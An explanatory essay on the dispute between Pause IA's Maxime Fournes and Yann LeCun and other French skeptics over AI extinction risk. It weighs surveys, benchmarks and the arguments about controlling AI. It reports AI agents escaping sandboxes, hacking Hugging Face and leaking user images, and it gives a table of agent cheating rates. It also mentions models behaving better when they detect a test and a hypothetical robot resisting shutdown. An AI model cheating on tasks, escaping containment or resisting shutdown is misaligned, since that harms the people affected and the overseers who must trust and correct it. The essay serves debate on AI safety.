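# Maxime Fournes versus Yann LeCun and French skeptics of AI existential risk

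## Who is arguing, and where the exchanges took place

Maxime Fournes is a French former machine learning engineer who campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. He and Pause IA, the association he helped found, believe such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Several prominent French technologists consider that danger unreal, negligible or too remote to guide policy. The best known is Yann LeCun, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Fournes and Pause IA have answered the skeptics at length, mostly in writing, but there is little sign that the skeptics have replied.

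### Fournes, LeCun and Pause IA

The fullest account of Fournes's career is *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a late 2025 announcement by PauseAI, the international campaign network to which Pause IA belongs. Fournes was working as a machine learning engineer when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and he began to think that risks most people had placed decades away were close. He took a sabbatical to consider his options and joined PauseAI in November 2023. Maisonneuve (2026), an admirer, credits him with more than ten years in AI in a LinkedIn post, *L'IA n'est pas sans danger*, but gives no source. The notes to delaware's podcast episode *AI: Existential threat or opportunity?* describe him as a co-founder of Pause IA.

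Fournes no longer runs the French association, Pause IA, from day to day and is now chief executive of PauseAI Global. Clémence Peyrot, who had managed campaigns for an animal advocacy group, succeeded him as director of Pause IA. Maisonneuve still called him Pause IA's president in May 2026, which may well be correct, since French associations often have both a president and a salaried director. According to PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*, the French association has its own governance, but its director reports to the international body's organising director.

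LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, as James Manyika recalls in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He was chief AI scientist at Meta's research group, FAIR, for years. He now chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and is a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in *Learning Abstractions*.

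In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say their ultimate goal is to prevent catastrophe by ensuring that nobody builds superintelligent systems, meaning those that exceed human cognitive abilities, before people know how to keep them safe and under control. They therefore publicly demand a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually anchored in a binding international treaty.

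When PauseAI announced Fournes's appointment, it was preparing a protest in Amsterdam for 13 December 2025, aimed at ASML. This Dutch firm is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for cutting-edge AI chips. PauseAI wanted ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, with an independent Dutch regulator to verify it. Such a pause would depend on controlling hardware, which is easier to count than software.

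### Extinction risk, language models and open models

Extinction risk, or existential risk, is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People in the field often estimate its probability, which they call p(doom). Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ranks scientists' estimates and explains that the term usually refers to an AI taking control of humanity. It can also cover a biological weapon designed with AI, a cyberattack that brings down society, or a nuclear war that an AI sets off.

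Some of those scenarios would leave survivors, so the numbers are hard to compare. Pause IA warns that the scientists on its list do not all use the same definition of catastrophe or the same time frame. In one forecasting study on the list, specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and the risk of a catastrophe at 12%, a fourfold difference due to the definition alone. On the same list, LeCun says the event is less likely than an asteroid strike, while Hinton, his fellow laureate, gives roughly even odds of a good outcome for humanity.

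Fournes is near the worried end. He told PauseAI that his opponents in the race want to create a "God-like entity", and that it would in all probability wipe out humanity. The case for a pause does not need odds that high. Pause IA ends its ranking by telling readers not to let AI companies gamble with their future, whatever their own p(doom), and someone who puts the risk at 5% could accept that. LeCun puts the risk at the level of an asteroid strike, which would leave hardly any gamble to stop.

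The AI systems under debate are mostly large language models (LLMs), the basis of current chatbots and agents. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct piece more likely. This process covers an enormous quantity of writing. Further training turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions. With software tools, the assistant can carry out tasks as an agent.

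Nobody in this process writes out the finished model's goals line by line, which is one reason people worry about controlling it. LeCun thinks the same technology is a dead end. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he told the journalist Steven Levy that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports.

An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. French writers often call this "open source", which is slightly inaccurate because the developer may keep the training data private. Meta released its Llama models this way while LeCun worked there, and the Paris company Mistral became known for its open models. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Much of the appeal of open models is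 that outsiders can also study them and build on them without permission.

### The AI Commission and the counter-report

The French government created its AI Commission in September 2023 to advise it. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, co-chaired it. LeCun was a member, as were Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Luc Julia, the Renault scientist who helped create the voice assistant Siri and is a well-known critic of AI alarm. The Commission's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), appeared on 13 March 2024.

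Pause IA answered with *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a 96-page critique that Fournes directed. It is the most substantial work he and his colleagues have addressed to the skeptics, and volunteers spent about 400 hours on it. It makes seven criticisms of the Commission and ends with four demands. The parts relevant to the dispute with LeCun cover the limits of current models, the control of more advanced ones, open models, and the commercial interests of some Commission members.

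Fourteen experts reviewed the counter-report and five organisations supported it, which is more checking than most campaign documents get. It is still not a neutral assessment, because the people behind it had already decided that they wanted a pause. Correcting a passage on machine learning also does not mean that an expert endorses the demands.

LeCun was one of several members of the Commission, and a committee's report is usually a compromise. Criticism of the report may therefore not apply to LeCun's own position, which he has argued for years in interviews and talks, in sharper terms than a government report would use. Most of the Commission's economic advice would also still hold if LeCun were wrong about the future of LLMs.

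### Talks, podcasts and posts

There is no known face-to-face debate between Fournes and LeCun. The counter-report was a written response, and neither LeCun nor the Commission is known to have published a reply. At VivaTech, LeCun directed his remarks at a whole school of thought, the people he calls "LLM pilled", and French Tech Journal's account of them does not mention Fournes.

PauseAI counts about 30 articles in the French press on Pause IA's protests under Fournes's leadership, along with television discussions and many podcast episodes that passed 100,000 views. The organisation is describing its own incoming chief executive, so this account is probably somewhat generous. Still, it suggests that he reaches a wide French audience without having to debate an opponent.

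The delaware episode is typical of the format. Fournes tells the host how he went from building AI to warning about it, and compares the devastation it could cause to that of the atomic bomb. They also discuss cybersecurity, the manipulation of information and the chance that an AI escapes control. The episode notes don't mention any skeptic. In December 2025 he was due to speak at a large AI conference in Paris and then take questions from the audience, which would have exposed him to objections from people in the industry.

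By 2026 much of Fournes's writing addressed people who already shared his fears, rather than skeptics such as LeCun. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement must prepare in advance to turn a sudden political opening into change. Fournes thought such an opening had arrived that autumn. The Center for AI Safety reported in "AISN #81" (September 2026) that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned that month with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within days of the resignation, Fournes published a post called *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything.*, urging readers to spend the next few days contacting journalists and policymakers, joining protests and speaking out under their own names. He described himself as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic".

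### The march of 14 November 2026

The campaign has included street protests for longer. In February 2025, PauseAI coordinated demonstrations in several countries around the AI summit that France was hosting. This was a larger action than its protests in thirteen countries the previous May. Pause IA called a march in Paris for Saturday 14 November 2026. Boero (2026) announced it eight days ahead in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, on the technology site Clubic.

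The organisers chose the route for its symbolism. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, marchers were to gather near the American embassy at 11:00, follow the Seine to a second rally near the Chinese embassy, and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at the APEC summit in China, to conclude an agreement to stop the AI arms race. Pause IA partnered with Stop The AI Race, a movement founded by Michaël Trazzi, and sister marches were planned in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

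About 150 people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), which drew on a reporter from Agence France-Presse. One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, explained the demand for a treaty by saying that if Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if the United States alone slows down, China does.

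The evidence for Paris is weaker. A photo album from the same weekend, 24.ae's *مظاهرات مناهضة للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Anti-AI demonstrations"), shows protests in several European and American cities but does not name the cities. The Paris march probably went ahead, but no press report confirms it or gives a turnout.

The two leaders gave the marchers a partial answer at most. According to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026), published on 19 November, five days after the planned march, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety.

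## Why LeCun and other French skeptics dismiss extinction risk

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun's view has hardly changed in three years. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he told Forlini (2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini noted in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three 2018 Turing laureates who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

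The "zero concerns" in that headline come from another part of the conversation, where LeCun was discussing a string of incidents with rogue AI agents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In 2023 LeCun was mostly defending chatbots, but now he has to account for software that breaks into other companies' computers. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators asked, but that the sandboxes (sealed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He said much the same in Seoul on 12 October about AI-related attacks on Korean financial firms. According to the Chinese finance site JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* ("Turing Award winner Yann LeCun", 2026), he blamed faulty sandboxes and companies that deployed agents without enough security expertise.

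LeCun also thinks the fear itself does harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May he described extinction fears as "extremely destructive" and said some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would end humanity. This is a reason to be careful when talking to teenagers, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. On that question, LeCun has a separate argument about what current AI is and how its successors will work. That autumn, French audiences could also hear him on the present and future of AI in a Sciences Po discussion posted online as AgoraVox's *Yann Le Cun : où va l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026).

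### What language models lack

LeCun's argument starts from AI's uneven abilities. He said in Seoul that AI can pass professional exams and prove mathematical theorems, yet robots still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old manages without training. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. He concludes that understanding the real world is harder than understanding language, which "turns out to be easy" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

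He traces the gap to how LLMs learn. Predicting the next piece of text works well where sequences are predictable, and he counts code and mathematics among these, but most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict than a sentence. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, which he defined in a lecture in April as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action it imagines taking, and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

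A system with such a model can plan. It considers several sequences of actions, uses f to predict where each would lead, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. LeCun told the Brown audience that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous". So he does regard current agents as a hazard, though an ordinary one that comes from their inability to foresee consequences.

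His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which his company is developing. A program that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste most of its computation on unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA system first converts its input into an abstract summary and then makes predictions about the summary. In an abstract for a Collège de France talk, written while he worked at Meta, LeCun said that training should make the summaries both as informative and as predictable as possible. Both aims are necessary because training only for predictability could produce blank summaries, while training only for informativeness could produce complete copies of the input, including the details that can't be predicted.

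In a study posted on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero report that a small model trained on the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*. This supports LeCun's choice of research programme, but it is weaker evidence about LLMs' limits, because a worse picture of the world may still be good enough for a great deal of work.

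LeCun concludes from this that human-level AI is a long way off. He said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards it, and that for 70 years the problem had always proved harder than they expected. The track record is a fair point, but his account of what AI can't do has been getting narrower. In May he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". By October he was saying that AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software, according to Park Ji-eun's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction", 2026). Those exceptions are large, because a machine that did harm through computers would not need physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

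### The error-accumulation argument

Since 2023 LeCun has also used a piece of arithmetic in his talks to explain why he thinks nobody can make LLMs reliable. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and every new token depends on those before it. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, that these chances are independent of one another, and that an answer which has gone off course never comes back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

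(1 − e)^n

If a model makes an error on an average of one token in a thousand (e = 0.001), a 1,000-token answer will be correct about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Because the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length, long tasks require extremely high accuracy per token. For a 5,000-token answer to be correct 90% of the time, e would have to fall to about one in 47,000.

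The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors cluster at a few difficult points rather than occurring independently, and most tokens (the end of a long word, a closing bracket) carry almost no risk. A model can also reread its work, notice a mistake and go back, so an error isn't final. If it fixes 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate drops from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the 5,000-token answer is correct about 95% of the time, even assuming independent errors. An agent can also get outside feedback by running the program it has just written.

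LeCun's remark about theorems is hard to reconcile with the formula. A single false step ruins a proof, so a machine whose errors compound should do worst on long proofs. He would say that mathematics is unusually predictable. It may matter more that mathematics and code are unusually easy to check, which gives a model many chances to find its errors. The formula describes a system that never goes back to correct its output, but current agents can do so.

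Even if the formula were right, it would show that LLMs are unreliable, not that they are safe. Someone who fears AI could take LeCun's figures as a reason not to trust agents with anything important.

### Domination, goals and guardrails

LeCun expects machines to rival people one day, but he dismisses the extinction risk partly because he thinks intelligence brings no wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, that people associate intelligence with the pursuit of power because humans are a social species in which natural selection rewarded status. In their view, AI has no such evolutionary history, and its designers have no reason to give it that drive.

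Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the best-known objection. He argues that a machine doesn't have to want power for its own sake to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it stays on. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is shut down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown even without an instinct for survival. The evolutionary argument doesn't answer this objection, because the robot's motive comes from its task. LeCun has to answer it by explaining how the machine's goals would be designed.

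That design adds safety conditions to the same planning procedure. The system looks for a sequence of actions that brings the predicted end state as close as possible to its goal, and rejects any sequence in which a predicted state along the way violates a condition. A kitchen robot fetching a knife might also have to keep the blade away from people. Before moving, it would discard a plan that swung the knife past someone's arm, even if that were the quickest route. To deal with Russell's robot, a designer would add a condition that the machine must never interfere with its off switch.

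An LLM has no comparable step. Its developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good behaviour, and hope the training carries over to requests they did not foresee. By Park's account, LeCun said in Seoul that fine-tuning can keep LLMs from giving dangerous answers. According to JRJ, he also conceded that it can hardly constrain them completely, and that clever prompts get past the restrictions. The two remarks are consistent if fine-tuning makes bad behaviour rare without ruling it out. Even rare failures may be too many for a system that acts on its own millions of times a day, which is a good reason to prefer LeCun's design if it works.

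Whether the design will work is an open question. The planner checks its predictions against the safety conditions, so a dangerous plan can pass if the world model mispredicts what an action will do or if the conditions leave out some kind of harm. A condition such as "do not manipulate the person giving you instructions" is much harder to specify than "keep the blade away from people". LeCun seems to have become a little more cautious. In the Collège de France abstract he wrote of safeguards that "guarantee the system's controllability and safety". In Seoul he said that building such checks is not simple, though he still thinks engineers can do it. No one has yet tried the design on a machine nearly as capable as the ones people worry about.

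### Why he opposes a pause

LeCun's case against slowing down depends on progress being gradual. He said in Seoul that AI improves step by step in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. Park reports him saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Engineers made air travel safe over decades by building aircraft, finding out how they failed and correcting the faults, rather than by reasoning about safety in advance. In a 2024 post on X, he compared demanding that we urgently work out how to control superhuman AI to demanding in 1925, before jet engines existed, a way to control airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

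On this view, a pause would gain nothing, because the people who paused would have only LLMs to study, which LeCun considers the wrong kind of system. It would also delay AI's benefits and the research that might produce controllable machines. He told Axios that AI does not differ in kind from earlier technological revolutions, and at VivaTech he compared LLMs to the printing press, which the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist. French Tech Journal reports that he dismissed doomsday security scenarios there by pointing to email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with. On 22 November he repeated the charge of medieval obscurantism, this time against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a quarrel over open models. Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d'Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d'IA* (2026) describes the quarrel.

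After spam, scams and plane crashes, people are still around to repair the damage. The aviation comparison therefore holds only if AI's early failures are small and teach engineers what they need to know about later, larger ones. LeCun treats the Hugging Face hack as that sort of failure, caused by a bad sandbox that somebody will improve next time. If he is right that progress is gradual, there will be many such warnings, but companies may not act on them. His own complaint that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity gives some reason to doubt that they will.

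The pause argument is also in tension with LeCun's work at AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build machines that can predict and plan. If the company succeeds, he will no longer be able to claim that there is nothing yet to make safe, and his case will depend entirely on the guardrails. The 1925 comparison is a reason to wait only until there is a design to secure.

### Other skeptics in France

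The AI Commission took up the question "Faut-il avoir peur de l'IA ?" ("Should we be afraid of AI?") in its report. Its general message, milder than his, was that AI should inspire neither too much pessimism nor too much optimism. It expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth. These are economic forecasts, and a reader could accept both while putting the risk of extinction at zero or at one in ten.

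Other skeptics reject LeCun's view that machines will eventually match human intelligence. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a human mind can, is about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Luc Julia called his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") and describes AI as a box of tools. This position is simpler than LeCun's but less robust, because someone who thinks general intelligence is a myth sees no need for guardrails against it and would have none in place if it arrived.

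Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works full-time in Paris at Inria, the national computer science institute, objects mainly to the vocabulary. In 2019 he was already warning that the term "artificial intelligence" would mislead people. In an interview with Libération (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he said that superintelligence is not an absurd idea but is a science-fiction term. He sees no harm in discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks that when it becomes the dominant way of talking about AI, it harms technological development, young people and the outlook of whole countries. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon, whereas LeCun is trying to build an intelligent machine.

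Jordan attributed the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to the people young AI employees associate with. He said many of them are about 25, come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never built a product for real customers. That may well describe part of the movement, but it can't explain why Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried.

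## Fournes's answer on the limits and control of AI

### Progress since the Commission's report

In their counter-report, Fournes and his colleagues say that the AI Commission judged the danger of AI by what systems had been able to do so far, as if progress would stop. They argue that the Commission should have considered what the next systems would be able to do, because its report was meant to guide years of public investment.

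Events since March 2024 have mostly supported his view. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, which proved a poor guide to what AI could do fourteen months later. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means it no longer separates strong models from one another.

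An estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, bears more directly on the pause debate. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can't retrace it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A single doubling of the pace is far from a runaway process, but it is the opposite of the levelling-off that the Commission's approach assumed.

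Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that produced the 3% and 12% risk figures on Pause IA's list. Its superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. The superforecasters also gave extinction a lower probability than the specialists did, at 0.38%. Misjudging a mathematics contest doesn't prove them wrong about extinction, but I expect anyone who relied on their low estimate to give it somewhat less weight now.

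### Whether success in mathematics carries over

LeCun can accept all these results without changing his mind, since he already grants that LLMs do well at mathematics and code. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of his talk in Seoul, he said the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shares at least part of his doubt. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered AI "nowhere near" human level. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed, and predicted at Davos that month that AI would take over the work of all software developers within a year.

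In November LeCun backed his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site DoNews reported. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to roughly 100 terabytes, almost all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about the same amount of data through vision alone. LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI.

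The arithmetic is correct (the child's total comes to 115 terabytes), but bytes are a poor measure of how much information a learner gets. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while a page of a physics textbook repeats itself very little. Children who are blind from birth also learn to reason well about the world. Developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and have them practise on problems whose answers a program can check.

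LeCun still has a good case about the physical world, and a mathematics benchmark can't refute it. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. If Fournes were claiming that LLMs will soon do everything a person can, the 2026 evidence would fall well short of supporting him.

His argument only requires that LLMs can speed up AI research, though. People do this research mostly in code and mathematics, the two fields where LeCun grants that LLMs excel. If METR is right that AI is already speeding it up, LLMs could help find the methods they lack, including a working version of LeCun's world model. A real limit on LLMs would then be weak evidence of how long people have to prepare for the systems that replace LLMs.

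### Why Fournes doubts that developers can control LLMs

Fournes starts his argument about control from the fact that developers train an LLM rather than program it, so they have no faulty line of code to find and correct when it misbehaves. He adds that they can't see how it works, and that it has abilities nobody planned.

LLMs are indeed opaque, though no longer completely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another produced its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. So specialists can now read parts of an LLM, with a great deal of work, but they can't rely on the model's own account of how it works. Checking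 whether an agent would deceive its operators to finish a job is far harder than tracing how a model adds two numbers.

Skeptics have a better reply on unplanned abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p then scores p^10. Gradual improvement in p therefore produces a sharp rise in the score, from 0.1% when p is 0.5 to 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95.

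This makes Fournes's point somewhat less mysterious, but the practical problem remains, because developers can use a smooth curve to anticipate only the skills they thought to measure. They can forecast a model's general improvement at predicting text fairly easily, but it is much harder to forecast which particular abilities will come with it.

LeCun agrees that LLMs are hard to control, and he proposes a planner that checks each action against built-in conditions. Part of Fournes's argument also applies to that design. The planner's world model would be a trained network that represents the world in abstract summaries it has learned. Before engineers could forbid plans in which someone gets hurt, they would have to find out how those summaries represent someone getting hurt. This is a smaller and perhaps more manageable form of the opacity problem. It doesn't make the design hopeless, but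 it is a reason to test it early.

### The rogue agents of 2026

The 2026 incidents gave this argument evidence from outside the laboratory. After the Hugging Face hack in July, Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI's rogue agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames poor human oversight as well as the leaky sandboxes, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". Forlini notes that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly called the hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Both may well be right about who is to blame, since a company that lets its agents break into someone else's computers should answer for it, whatever the technical cause.

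LeCun's account seems weakest to me on the technical cause. The agents may have been pursuing their assigned task, as he says, but they left the sandbox that, by his own account, their operators meant them to stay in. Geoffrey Hinton describes the same behaviour and finds it alarming. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said of AI systems in September, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton thinks such a system may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if no bad actor is involved. An agent that treats the sandbox as an obstacle to its task is close to what he has in mind. Yoshua Bengio has a related fear that machines could have their own "preservation goals" within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

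A better sandbox would presumably have stopped the July hack, and everyone in this dispute should want one. But a sandbox works only while its builders can anticipate every way out the agent can find, and that gets harder as agents improve. Forlini writes that an OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that the labs are weak on cybersecurity, but counted this among the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". Other insiders also drew a more pessimistic conclusion than LeCun. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) reports that by the end of July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta AI had signed a petition for a slowdown.

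LeCun usually answers such demands with his jet-engine comparison. He was already making it in 2023, when he also said it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key", as Fortune (2023) reported. Even if the comparison holds for human-level AI, it can't apply to the agents of 2026, which already exist and have access to other people's computers.

### What cheating rates say about extinction

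A few incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. Better figures came in early December, when the security start-up Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026), a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on the task:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
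| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread gives LeCun's side some support. Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so cheating is not a fixed property of LLMs, and something developers do makes a large difference, as one would expect if cheating were an engineering problem.

Still, even the best model sometimes cheats. An agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% that handled 10,000 jobs a day would cheat on about 80. Developers have strong commercial reasons to eliminate this, since customers don't want to pay for faked work. If developers could simply give models the goals they wanted, every rate in the table should be near zero. The figures are therefore evidence about control, and on the whole they support Fournes's position.

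Gray Swan's tests don't give a probability of extinction. For humanity to lose control for good, someone has to build a system capable of taking it, that system has to pursue something incompatible with human control, people have to fail to stop it, and the loss has to be permanent. The overall risk is the product of these four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If each is 50%, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is 0.01%. The tests mostly provide evidence about the second step, whether a system pursues the wrong thing, and only for today's systems, which are not capable of taking over.

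Even that link is weak. A security company chose the twenty-five scenarios rather than sampling them from ordinary work, so the rate in daily use could be higher or lower. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which would make a low score less reassuring. And cheating on a task is mostly a shortcut, which is very different from planning to disempower anyone. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree on whether the extinction risk is 20% or one in a million.

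### Two letters and a survey

Since tests can't establish the probability, Fournes turns to expert opinion. He argues that when experts disagree about an outcome as bad as extinction, a government must examine both sides seriously, and that the Commission did not. He also accuses it of confusing two open letters from 2023 and of counting only 60 experts among the signatories.

The letters had different aims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed only the May statement, as did Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies went on training larger models. Treating the two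 letters as one obscures the fact that people who had no intention of pausing still took extinction seriously.

Fournes is also right about the number, unless one defines "expert" very narrowly. The May statement had more than 350 signatories when it appeared, many of them AI researchers. The March letter gathered over 30,000 names, though some of the early ones were unreliable, and LeCun had to deny publicly that he had signed it. Signatures are weak evidence, however, because only people who agree with a letter sign it.

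Fournes also cites better evidence, a survey in which 1,714 experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, surveyed people with papers at six leading AI venues. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,714 appears to be the number who answered this question. The date is correct if human-level AI means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the estimate is unstable. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date moved to 2116. A year earlier, the survey had put the 50% date for the first question at 2060.

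The answers on extinction support Fournes's case more. Depending on the wording, the median researcher put the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or 10%, which Pause IA reports correctly in its ranking. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most people contacted didn't reply, and those who did may not be typical. But the results suggest that the profession neither agrees with LeCun nor divides neatly into two camps.

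Newer surveys partly support each side. In a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, found that 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. LeCun shares this view, although the survey predates the progress of 2026. About 70% also opposed halting research on general intelligence until people can fully control it, a result unfavorable to Pause IA. The same year, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the standard name for the reasoning behind Stuart Russell's coffee robot, and the least worried tended to know least about such ideas. The sample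 is small, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from people who are unfamiliar with the argument they reject.

### How far precaution goes

Suppose someone is 90% confident that LeCun is right and the risk is practically nil, and gives the remaining 10% to a view on which the risk is one in ten. Their overall estimate is 1%, nearly all of it from the view they think is probably wrong, so a split among experts matters a great deal when the outcome is extinction. To estimate the risk as low as that of an asteroid strike, they would have to be almost certain that LeCun is right, not just find him more convincing than Hinton.

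A skeptic can fairly object that this reasoning gives too much power to anyone who predicts a large enough disaster. The only defence is to ask how good the minority's reasons are. Here the minority (if it is one) includes two of the three 2018 Turing laureates, and the 2026 incidents fit at least part of what they predicted, which seems easily enough to justify considering their arguments.

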